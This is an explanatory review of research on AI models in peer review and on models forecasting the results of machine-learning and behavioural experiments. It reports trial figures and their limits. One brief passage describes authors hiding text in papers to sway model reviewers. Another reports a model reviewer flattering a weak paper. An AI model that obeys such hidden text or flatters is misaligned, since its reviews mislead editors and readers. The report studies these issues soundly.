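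Style may explain some of the preference. In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 ICLR papers in both a more confident and a more cautious style, while keeping the scientific content the same. The cautious versions had about 14 hedging expressions per thousand words, and the confident ones had fewer than one. Model reviewers from several companies consistently preferred the confident versions. Whether the English read like a native speaker's mattered much less. The added caution may have changed some of the papers' claims, since an automatic check found the cautious versions slightly less faithful to the originals. Still, authors who are honest about their uncertainty could get worse reviews than those who aren't, and a model that writes confidently by default would have an advantage even if the reviewer didn't recognize its work.

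## What happened when conferences used model-written reviews?

Conferences have used models to give reviewers feedback, to write an extra review of every paper and, in one case, to do most of the reviewing. Authors and reviewers mostly found the comments useful. In randomized trials at ICLR 2025 and ICML 2026, the models had no clear effect on which papers were accepted. But neither trial tested the most worrying use, in which a reviewer has a model do the whole review without telling anyone.

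### Feedback for reviewers at ICLR 2025

Authors often complain about vague reviews, such as those that call a paper "not novel" without naming an earlier one. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback from a model could get reviewers to fix such comments. They randomly split ICLR's papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would get feedback.

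An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read it alongside the paper. Two copies of the model drafted suggestions for the reviewer, and other copies merged them, removed the wrong or petty ones and formatted the rest. The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. It did not judge the paper or add criticisms. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

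Of the 44,831 reviews, 22,467 were in the feedback group and 18,946 received feedback. Most of the others were already good enough.

| Outcome | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who revised their review | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| Average words added to the review | 7 | 21 |
| Average length of the authors' reply, in words | 807 | 855 |
| Average length of the reviewer's answer, in words | 110 | 116 |
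| Reviewers who changed a score during the discussion | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The difference in acceptance could be due to chance, and average scores did not change measurably. That isn't surprising, since the system never commented on whether a paper was good. The trial shows that a model can get some reviewers to write more, and probably more clearly, but not how well it judges research.

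Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Across the whole trial, reviewers adopted about 18%.

More specific comments are not always better. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After the system flagged that the paper already included results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked for Llama 3 results on a particular dataset. The new question is clearer, but it gives the authors more work, even though the original question already had an answer.

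### An extra review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI, another large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Its organizers added one clearly labeled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. The AI review had no score or recommendation, and every paper still got at least two human reviews in the first round.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked. A model examined each paper in five stages, covering its overall argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the experiments and mathematics, and search the web to compare the paper with earlier work. It then combined its findings into a draft review, criticized the draft for unsupported claims, and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less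 than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. The full system caught 64% of the errors planted in papers to test it, compared with 43% for a single prompt.

The organizers then surveyed authors, reviewers and chairs, who returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews. On a scale from -2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The lead was largest for finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that the respondent had not considered (0.61). But respondents also thought the AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues (0.38), contained more technical errors of their own (0.22) and gave slightly more bad advice (0.11). In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI reviews misjudged novelty and significance, the qualities that take the most research taste to judge.

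These ratings may be biased in favor of the AI reviews. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and an author may resent a human review that came with a low score, whereas the AI reviews had no scores. Consistent with this, reviewers and chairs had a weaker preference for AI reviews. The survey was also voluntary, so the respondents may not be representative.

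Every paper in the pilot got an AI review, so the pilot can't show whether the reviews changed any decisions. Of the reviewers and chairs, 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and 56% said it had not. Nearly half (47%) said it found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it missed points a person would have caught.

### Models as the main reviewers

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, gave models much more power. AI also did much of the research, and every accepted paper listed a model as its first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, without seeing the models' reviews. The organizers considered both sets of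 reviews and accepted 48 papers.

The organizers had used past ICLR papers to adjust the models' instructions until the scores followed human scores as closely as possible. Even so, the average correlation between two models' scores was only 0.48, and some models gave much lower scores than others.

| Model | Average score, all submissions | Average gap from the expert's score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
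| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The experts seem to have rated these 79 papers much lower than the models did. The top score is 6, so if Gemini was nearly always more generous than the expert, a gap of 2.73 means the experts' average was at most about 3.3. Some of this gap would appear with any reviewers, since the models had picked these papers for their high scores. But some of it looks like flattery. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the expert suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the good results.

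The models caught real mistakes. For example, all three flagged that one paper's abstract didn't match its contents. But no expert scored the 174 papers that the models rejected, so nobody knows how many of those were good.

### Allowing or banning models at ICML 2026

ICML banned reviewers from using models in 2025, then introduced two policies for 2026. The conservative one still bans models completely. The permissive one lets reviewers use models to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review. Authors could require the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of papers.

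In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial of the two policies. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, they moved a random 10% to the conservative one. ICML accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were almost identical (3.31 and 3.32 out of 6). Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

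Area chairs also rated the permissive reviews slightly higher for quality. But quality did not differ in a second part of the trial, which randomized reviewers and compared their reviews of the same papers. Length may partly explain the first result. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. The same bias could have inflated the 89% preference for revised reviews at ICLR.

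The trial is good evidence that letting reviewers use a model for reading and polishing hardly affects decisions. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used a model, compared with 22.5% under the conservative one, so the policies clearly led to different behavior.

The trial is much weaker evidence about reviews that models write. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, classed 48% of the reviews from the randomized conservative group as human-written, compared with 35% from the permissive group. The policy therefore changed whether a human or a model wrote the text in only about 13% of reviews. The average difference in scores between the two groups was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of 0.07 points. But if the whole effect came from that 13% of reviews, model-written text could raise scores by half a point and the trial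 would probably have missed it.

### Other trials in 2026

Comparisons of AI and human reviews for journals have produced conflicting results. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could devise. They also cite two smaller comparisons. In one, which covered 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria. These studies compare only the reviews, so they can't show whether a journal that relied on AI reviews would publish better papers.

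NeurIPS is running a trial that should provide more evidence on how people and models work together. According to NeurIPS, each participating reviewer writes some reviews alone, some with a model and little guidance, and some with a model and structured guidance, in random order. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, is comparing the usefulness and accuracy of reviews from different AI tools, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details — Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026).

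### Reviews that models write in secret

While organizers ran these trials, many reviewers started using models on their own. Pangram's developers estimated that models wrote 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews in full and that more than half of the reviews showed signs of AI use, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). A similar test classed nearly all ICLR 2022 reviews as human-written, so Pangram's AI detector probably rarely flags text written without AI.

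It is harder to tell a review that a model wrote from one that a model only polished. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's detector classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and 32% as human reviews that a model had refined. The other detector, which looks at the content of the comments, classed 5% as AI-generated and 61% as refined. Both results suggest that a model helped with most of the reviews, but the share that a model wrote entirely is uncertain.

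Estimates of how many reviewers broke ICML's ban vary even more:

| Method | Apparent violations of the ban |
|---|---|
| Hidden watermark in each paper's file | 1.5% of reviews |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers |
| Pangram, on a sample | 48% of reviews |

The watermark could catch only reviewers who gave the file to a model and pasted in its answer. The survey left out the reviewers whom ICML had caught, and some respondents may not have been honest. Pangram's figure is probably too high as a measure of serious violations, because it includes reviews that mix human and AI text. The survey figure seems the most believable of the three, though a little low.

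Reviews written with AI seem to give slightly higher scores. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews with AI help. These reviews gave the higher score in 53.4% of pairings with human reviews. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared 9,000 fully human reviews from ICLR 2026 with 9,000 that seemed to be fully AI-written. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The paper calls this 10% higher, though the averages differ by about 7%.

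Neither comparison proves that models caused the higher scores. Reviewers short on time may be more likely both to use a model and to recommend accepting a weak paper.

### What the conferences now allow

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML used the watermark to catch 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use models but did so in 795 reviews. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers by 398 of these reviewers, who had to review because they had submitted a paper. The organizers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at about 1 in 10,000.

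After complaints about AI-written reviews in November 2025, ICLR (2025) stressed that reviewers must disclose any use of a model and answer for what it writes. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now also requires anyone who uses a model to submit their original assessment in their own words and their exchanges with the model. The conference may reject all of a reviewer's papers if a review contains AI-generated falsehoods. The original assessment should help chairs see whether the judgment was the reviewer's own, although a dishonest reviewer could have a model write that too.

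The 2026 NeurIPS handbook forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with any model that the conference hasn't approved. This rule protects confidential work and still allows the conference's own trial.

In the ICML survey, 54% of respondents supported trying out clearly labeled AI reviews alongside human ones, and 30% opposed it.

### For and against model reviewers

The strongest argument for model reviewers is the number of papers. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and AAAI needed a committee of more than 28,000 people. Models are fast and cheap, and 76% of the ICML reviewers who used one said it saved them time. But AAAI's extra review didn't remove any work. AAAI still needed every human review, and people had one more review to read, and many found it too long. To reduce the load substantially, a conference would have to let models replace some of its reviewers,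 and none of these trials measured how that would affect decisions.

Supporters also argue that models are more consistent than people. AAAI's trial gives this some support, since authors' ratings of how thorough the reviews were varied less for AI reviews than for human ones. But different models can still disagree with each other. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and another did so for all 200. A conference that relied on one model would treat papers more evenly, but its standard would depend heavily on which model it picked.

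Relying on one model would also mean repeating its mistakes. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that even different models repeat one another's criticisms far more than people do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) attributes another result from ICLR 2026 to this similarity. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time, but the higher average AI score only 71% of the time.

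Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%, so much of the gap came from how many reviews each paper had. Area chairs may also have given less weight to reviews that looked AI-written, which would lower the AI figure even if the scores were just as good.

Authors can exploit a predictable reviewer. Some have hidden text in their papers to sway model reviewers, and *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports on how vulnerable these tools are. NeurIPS prohibits all attempts to manipulate reviewing. Agents4Science scanned every submission for such attempts, found two and accepted neither paper. Some respondents at both AAAI and ICML also worried that authors would write in the style that models prefer, which rules like these don't prevent.

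The evidence on whether models make human reviewers less attentive is mixed. Among ICML reviewers who used a model, 38% said they felt more engaged in reviewing and only 9% felt less engaged. But people may not notice or admit that they are paying less attention, and one reviewer acknowledged that a model may have changed their final judgment.

The loss is much clearer when a model's review secretly replaces a person's. ICLR papers had about four reviewers each in 2025. If that was still true in 2026 and models wrote 21% of the reviews, the average paper lost almost one of its four human readers. If the true figure was 5%, about one paper in five lost a human reader. An area chair who knows that a model wrote a review can ask someone else to read the paper, which is a good reason to insist on disclosure even where a ban could not be enforced.

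## Can models predict which machine-learning ideas will work?

In machine learning, researchers can usually find out whether an idea works by running it and checking the score. They have used these scores to test whether models can predict the results. In the most detailed of these tests, from October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt for 82% of ideas. It was much less accurate about the size of the effect.

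### A first test against experts

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two ideas for reaching the same goal, such as getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and asked which one won on more benchmarks, or standard tests. They took the ideas and results from conference papers and only compared ideas tested in the same paper, which gave them 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the stated knowledge cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1.

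GPT-4.1 picked the better idea 51.9% of the time, even with an agent that found and summarized related papers for it. OpenAI's o3 did about as well. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further on examples of this task), its accuracy rose to 77%.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which may be slightly too harsh. Like Tong and colleagues, they gave credit only for answers that stayed right when the order was reversed. Under that rule, a model that guessed at random would score 25% if it guessed again after the reversal, but 50% if it kept its first choice. How close GPT-4.1 was to guessing therefore depends on how often reversing the order changed its answer.

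The fine-tuned system also beat human experts, though the margin was small enough that it could be luck. On 45 difficult pairs about language models, the system was right on 29 (64.4%), while the majority vote of five researchers was right on 22 (48.9%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were in, raises the human score to 27.

The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair and seem to have had very little idea which method would win. Each of them agreed with the majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between conference reviewers. But a researcher's own vote counts toward the majority, so five people choosing by coin toss would agree with their majority 69% of the time.

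The system was also right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%) built from unpublished ideas. Each pair compared a new idea with the standard method it was meant to improve on. The ideas came from a project in which Si and colleagues had researchers carry out proposals written by humans and AI. Random guessing would do at least this well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

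### Learning from leaderboards

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar results from a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks, which rank methods by benchmark score. Under the same strict rule about order, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 25% before fine-tuning, the rate expected from blind guessing, and 77.1% after. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without fine-tuning.

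The small model's lead disappeared outside language tasks. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. These pairs were harder in general, partly because the main test had left out near-ties and this one hadn't. But the small model's score fell 31 points from the main test, compared with 15 for GPT-5, so much of what it had learned was probably specific to language methods.

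It did learn something more general, since one version scored 67.5% on the test pairs that Wen and colleagues built. But this version's explanations became shorter and shallower during training, and it sometimes preferred an idea for being "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates.

### Models without special training

Frontier models no longer need special training to beat chance at this task. GPT-5 scored 61.1% on the leaderboard pairs, where guessing would score 25%. Frontier models without special training also beat chance in other tests from 2026, where guessing would score 50%.

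In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formed 18,438 pairs from 895 complete programs that AI agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks. They asked language models which program in each pair scored higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, while a rule that always picked the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time.

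The models seem to have considered whether each method suited the data. Accuracy was 56.7% with only the task and the code, and 61.3% with a written description of the data added. A description of unrelated data made almost no difference (56.8%).

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested newer models on 1,000 pairs of programs, again written by agents, after removing near-ties. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right 65% to 67% of the time. Foster and colleagues asked only for comparisons because early trials had suggested that models were unreliable at predicting actual scores.

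### Predicting the size of an effect

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models for actual scores. They chose eight small tasks from past public competitions, such as identifying dog breeds from photos and predicting taxi fares, and started each with a middling program. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to the program, implemented them, and then proposed two further changes to each of the four new programs. That made 12 ideas per model on each task, or 288 in total, of which 269 gave usable results.

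For half of the ideas, Bansal and colleagues asked for a change that would make the score worse but that a competent researcher might still propose in good faith, so that there were failures as well as successes to predict. They then gave five models the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact code change, and asked them to predict the new score. To combine results across tasks, they expressed each score change in standard deviations (SD) of the actual score changes on that task.

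| Model | R squared | Right direction | Average prediction when the real change was 1 SD | Average real change when the prediction was 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 SD | 0.80 SD |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 SD | 0.72 SD |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 SD | 0.68 SD |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 SD | 0.72 SD |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 SD | 0.62 SD |

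Always predicting a worse score would have been right for at most about 57% of the ideas, so all five models did better than that simple rule. Many of the ideas barely changed the score, and every model predicted the direction correctly more often when Bansal and colleagues left those out. They did not test human researchers, so the study can't show whether 82% is better than an expert would do.

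When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1 SD, the real gain was about 0.8 SD on average, as the last column shows. The forecasts were therefore somewhat too bold, and a user should shrink them rather than enlarge them. The last column follows from the others because the two slopes multiply to R squared. Bansal and colleagues conclude from the fourth column that every model underestimates large changes. This is true of the changes that turned out to be large, but it would be true of almost any forecaster with incomplete information, since part of every large effect is unexpected.

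Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R squared of 0.94 on a task about detecting toxic comments but 0.39 on one about dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on a tabular-data task to 0.02 on a leaf-classification task. Each task had only about 34 ideas, so one or two extreme results could change these figures considerably.

One such result came from a task about predicting which online requests for free pizza succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding an input that showed whether the data named the person who gave the pizza. A request has a giver only if it succeeded, so this input nearly reveals the answer, and the score rose by 2.75 SD. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96 SD, while Kimi K3 had predicted a drop of 0.54 SD. Noticing a flaw like this in the data is useful, but it isn't what most people mean by a good research idea.

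On the dog breed task, the mistake went in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra was asked for a harmful change and proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times stronger in the first stage of training. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would lower the score by 1.29 SD, but the score rose by 1 SD.

More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Opus 5.5's R squared rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest, but the two weaker models' scores hardly changed. The results of the ideas didn't depend much on which model wrote the code. When Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 carried out the same 66 ideas, their results were within 0.25 SD of each other for 58 of them.

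Models showed no sign of favoring their own ideas. A model's forecast for its own idea was 0.01 SD more optimistic than the other models' forecasts for the same idea, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.06 to 0.08. Model judges do seem to favor AI-written ideas when they score novelty, but forecasting a measured score may leave less room for that kind of preference.

### What a correlation is worth

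An R squared of 0.49 can be very useful for choosing among many ideas. Suppose a model forecasts the results of ten ideas, and a researcher runs only the one with the highest forecast. Assume also that forecasts and results both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and have a positive linear relationship.

The largest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 SD above the mean. The top forecast will therefore be about 1.54 SD above the average forecast. If forecasts and results have a correlation of r, only a fraction r of that lead will show up in the result, because the rest is error. So

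expected gain over an average idea = r × 1.54 SD

Choosing the best idea would gain 1.54 SD, and the model's choice would gain that amount multiplied by the model's correlation, r. Opus 5.5's correlation is 0.7 (the square root of 0.49), so its choice would gain 1.08 SD. Kimi K3's correlation is 0.36, so its choice would gain 0.55 SD.

Without any forecasts, a researcher could run several randomly chosen ideas and keep the best. Running two would gain 0.56 SD on average, so Kimi K3's advice is worth about one extra experiment. Running four would gain 1.03 SD and running five would gain 1.16 SD, so Opus 5.5's advice saves three or four extra experiments. Even with 100 ideas to choose from, Kimi K3 would gain about 0.90 SD, less than Opus 5.5 gains with ten.

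The same assumptions make it possible to compare these results with the tests that used pairs. A judge with correlation r should pick the better of two random ideas with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. This gives 75% for Opus 5.5 and 62% for Kimi K3. Opus 5.5 therefore looks somewhat better than the models that Foster and colleagues tested, although the ideas were different.

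The normal distribution fits only roughly, because most of the changes that Bansal and colleagues measured were close to zero and a few were very large. How much a model helps therefore depends a lot on whether it spots the rare large improvements. In the pizza task, Opus 5.5 would have put the best change near the top of its list, and Kimi K3 would have put it near the bottom. The formula also measures gains relative to the average idea, so if the average idea makes a program worse, an idea 0.55 SD better may still not be an improvement.

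### Past records and small trials

Models predict much better when they are given the results of similar experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which had used about 172,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. They measured rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the results. Across five settings, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 with no records of earlier experiments and 0.77 with records from the same setting.

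In one of these settings, the records mattered more than the choice of model or the amount of reasoning. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort increased it to 0.89. Wang and colleagues tried 13 models there, and the worst with records beat the best without them.

Some of this gain probably comes from looking up near matches. A simple method that averages the results of the most similar past experiments reached 0.78 in the same setting. But records from other settings also helped, even after Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicates. These records raised Opus 5's average across five settings from 0.63 to 0.73, while the simple method averaged 0.36. In one case, the simple method predicted that a variant of Muon, a training algorithm, would help because similar changes had helped elsewhere.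 But the program already used Muon, and the change made it worse, as Opus 5 had predicted without any records.

Better predictions also led to better choices. In a setting where models learn to write code, the task was to pick three of 16 experiments. Random picks fell short of the best available result by 4.2 percentage points on average. Opus 5 fell short by 2.2 points on its own and by 0.8 points with records of just 34 earlier experiments. *MLE-World* (2026) also found that past runs help. A model trained on them predicted outcomes better than much larger models without that training.

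A small trial can help even more than extra reasoning. When Foster and colleagues let an agent run cut-down versions of two programs for five minutes before choosing between them, accuracy rose to 79%. Four hours of trials raised it only to 84%. They then had a smaller model choose among 15 candidates at each step of an agent's search. With or without trials, the agent needed about 15 hours to match its previous 24-hour results.

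Researchers often watch the start of a training run and stop it if it looks hopeless. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed 11 models the first fifth of real training runs, along with the settings and code, and scored their predictions on a scale where 0 means repeating the last value and 1 is perfect. On smooth curves, the best model scored 0.66. A standard curve-fitting method with no information about the experiment beyond the curve scored 0.62, so the models' knowledge added little there. On noisy curves from reinforcement learning, the best model scored 0.43 and the curve-fitting method 0.13. No method could reliably tell which runs would eventually fail.

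### What could inflate these scores

The most obvious worry is that the models' training data already contained the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that stated knowledge cutoffs are unreliable and that training data may cover events from a few months after them. Limiting a search to old documents doesn't fully solve the problem, since search engines rank old pages partly by what became important afterwards. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's virology institute. Wen and colleagues used a date-limited search.

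Memorization is a greater concern for the leaderboard test, because many of its ideas and results were public long before GPT-5 or Qwen3 was trained. The competitions that Bansal and colleagues used are also old and widely discussed, so Opus 5.5's training data may include discussions of what worked for detecting toxic comments. But memorization probably doesn't explain all of the models' success. On tasks that they keep private, Jaffe and Sherburn found that models had closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best achievable forecast.

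Researchers mostly publish new methods that beat old ones, so a judge tested on published papers could also do well by working out which idea is newer. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. But Mule and colleagues found that most of their trained models favored newer ideas on the easiest pairs. The test on unpublished ideas avoids this problem, which is one reason to take its 63.6% more seriously than the 77%.

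The wording of an idea can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy on one set of forecasting questions that a model had written from news reports after the events. To look for such cues, Wen and colleagues had a model suggest how the ideas their system preferred might differ from the others, and tested 289 of these differences. The system was right 81% of the time when a cue pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser. Being aimed at a specific problem was one of the cues with a larger gap, at 81% and 62%. The system therefore benefits from these cues, or from something correlated with them, but doesn't depend on them entirely.

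Half of the ideas came from a request for harmful changes, which may be the most serious problem for anyone who wants to use the results of Bansal and colleagues. Someone who knew only which request had produced each idea, and assumed that the request had succeeded, would have been right about the direction of the idea's effect up to 74% of the time, close to GPT-6 Astra's 76%. The forecasting models weren't given the request, but they may have identified some of the harmful ideas as a kind that rarely works.

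A researcher choosing among serious attempts to improve a program faces a narrower range of results, which lowers correlations, as it does for grant reviewers. If leaving out the deliberately harmful ideas reduced the variance of the results by a third, and Opus 5.5's errors stayed the same size, its R squared would fall from 0.49 to about 0.24. Its pick from ten ideas would then capture about half of the available gain instead of 70%.

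## Can models predict the results of behavioral and economic experiments?

Experiments on people can take months and cost a lot, so a good forecast could save even more time and money than in machine learning. Models are fairly good at forecasting which treatments will have large effects and which will do almost nothing. When GPT-6 Astra forecast the results of 21 recent economics papers, its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect from the other papers. There is much less evidence that models can tell which of several similar treatments will work best.

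### Two ways to get a forecast

One method is to have a model play the participants. The model receives a profile, such as a 39-year-old American man with a college education and conservative views. It then reads what a real participant would have read and answers the survey question. The researcher repeats this for many profiles and calculates

predicted effect = average answer with the treatment − average answer without it

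The other method is to give the model the study plan and ask it to predict the effect directly. This also works for experiments that are hard to turn into a conversation, such as a trial of summer college courses. The researcher can ask the model how uncertain its forecast is.

Researchers usually state effects in standard deviations (SD) to compare different outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the SD is √(p(1 − p)). In a hospital where 12% of patients miss their appointments, the SD is about 0.32, so a drop of one percentage point is an effect of about 0.03 SD. An error of 0.053 SD would be about 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the effect of the reminder text in the earlier example.

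### Simulated participants

In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans, and had GPT-4, a model from 2023, simulate the participants. In total, the experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) puts the correlation at 0.81 for the 156 comparisons about which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, which are usually more accurate than one person's. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues,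 2024) had found the same for one large study of emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

GPT-4 probably wasn't just repeating results from its training data. Many of the 70 studies came out after that data ended, and the model's accuracy stayed high for those. In the 2024 version of their work, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies and 0.85 overall.

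The predicted effects were much too large, though, at around twice the real size according to a commentary on the study by the economist Steve Bickley. If the real effect is 0.1 SD and the model predicts 0.2, its error is as large as if it had predicted no effect. Consistent with this, Shao and colleagues found that the average squared error of GPT-4's predictions was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero, but 66% lower after they rescaled the predictions for each study using the results of the other studies. The predictions contained a lot of information about which effects were larger, but correcting their size required real results.

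This exaggeration could leave a study that relied on it with too few participants. Suppose a researcher uses GPT-4's prediction to choose a sample size that gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The sample size needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so if the prediction is twice the real effect, the study will have only a quarter of the participants it needs and about a 29% chance of detecting the effect.

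Small effects can also make a model look better than it is. Shao and colleagues tested whether each prediction was reliably within 0.2 SD of the real effect. GPT-4 passed on 58 of 156 comparisons, but a prediction of zero would also have passed on 42 of those. The other 16 are better evidence of skill, since a model that ignored the treatments would have produced only one or two of them by chance.

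### Forecasts from study plans

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to predict effects directly. Vivalt used two public registries to collect plans for studies whose results first appeared in 2026. Most of the studies were randomized trials, on subjects such as AI tutoring, job searches, savings in Kenya and nursing home admissions. Claude Opus 5 wrote questions from the plans without seeing the results, and GPT-6 Astra checked them. Vivalt then matched the questions to reported results and removed poor matches, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

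Each model predicted only results released after its knowledge cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. The table gives the average squared error on these papers, counting each paper equally.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
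| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's error was 47% lower than that of always predicting zero. Part of the remaining error comes from sampling noise in the studies. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's error was 62% lower. The newer models were clearly better than GPT-5.1 but differed little from one another.

The average effect in other papers is an easy benchmark to beat because it ignores what the study is about. Vivalt therefore also used an older collection of development studies to test how well earlier trials of the same type of program predict a new one. These predictions had a median error of 0.093 SD, but the effects in that collection were also larger. After Vivalt adjusted for this, Astra's squared error was still about 40% lower than that of the predictions from earlier trials, though with so few papers the difference could be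 due to chance.

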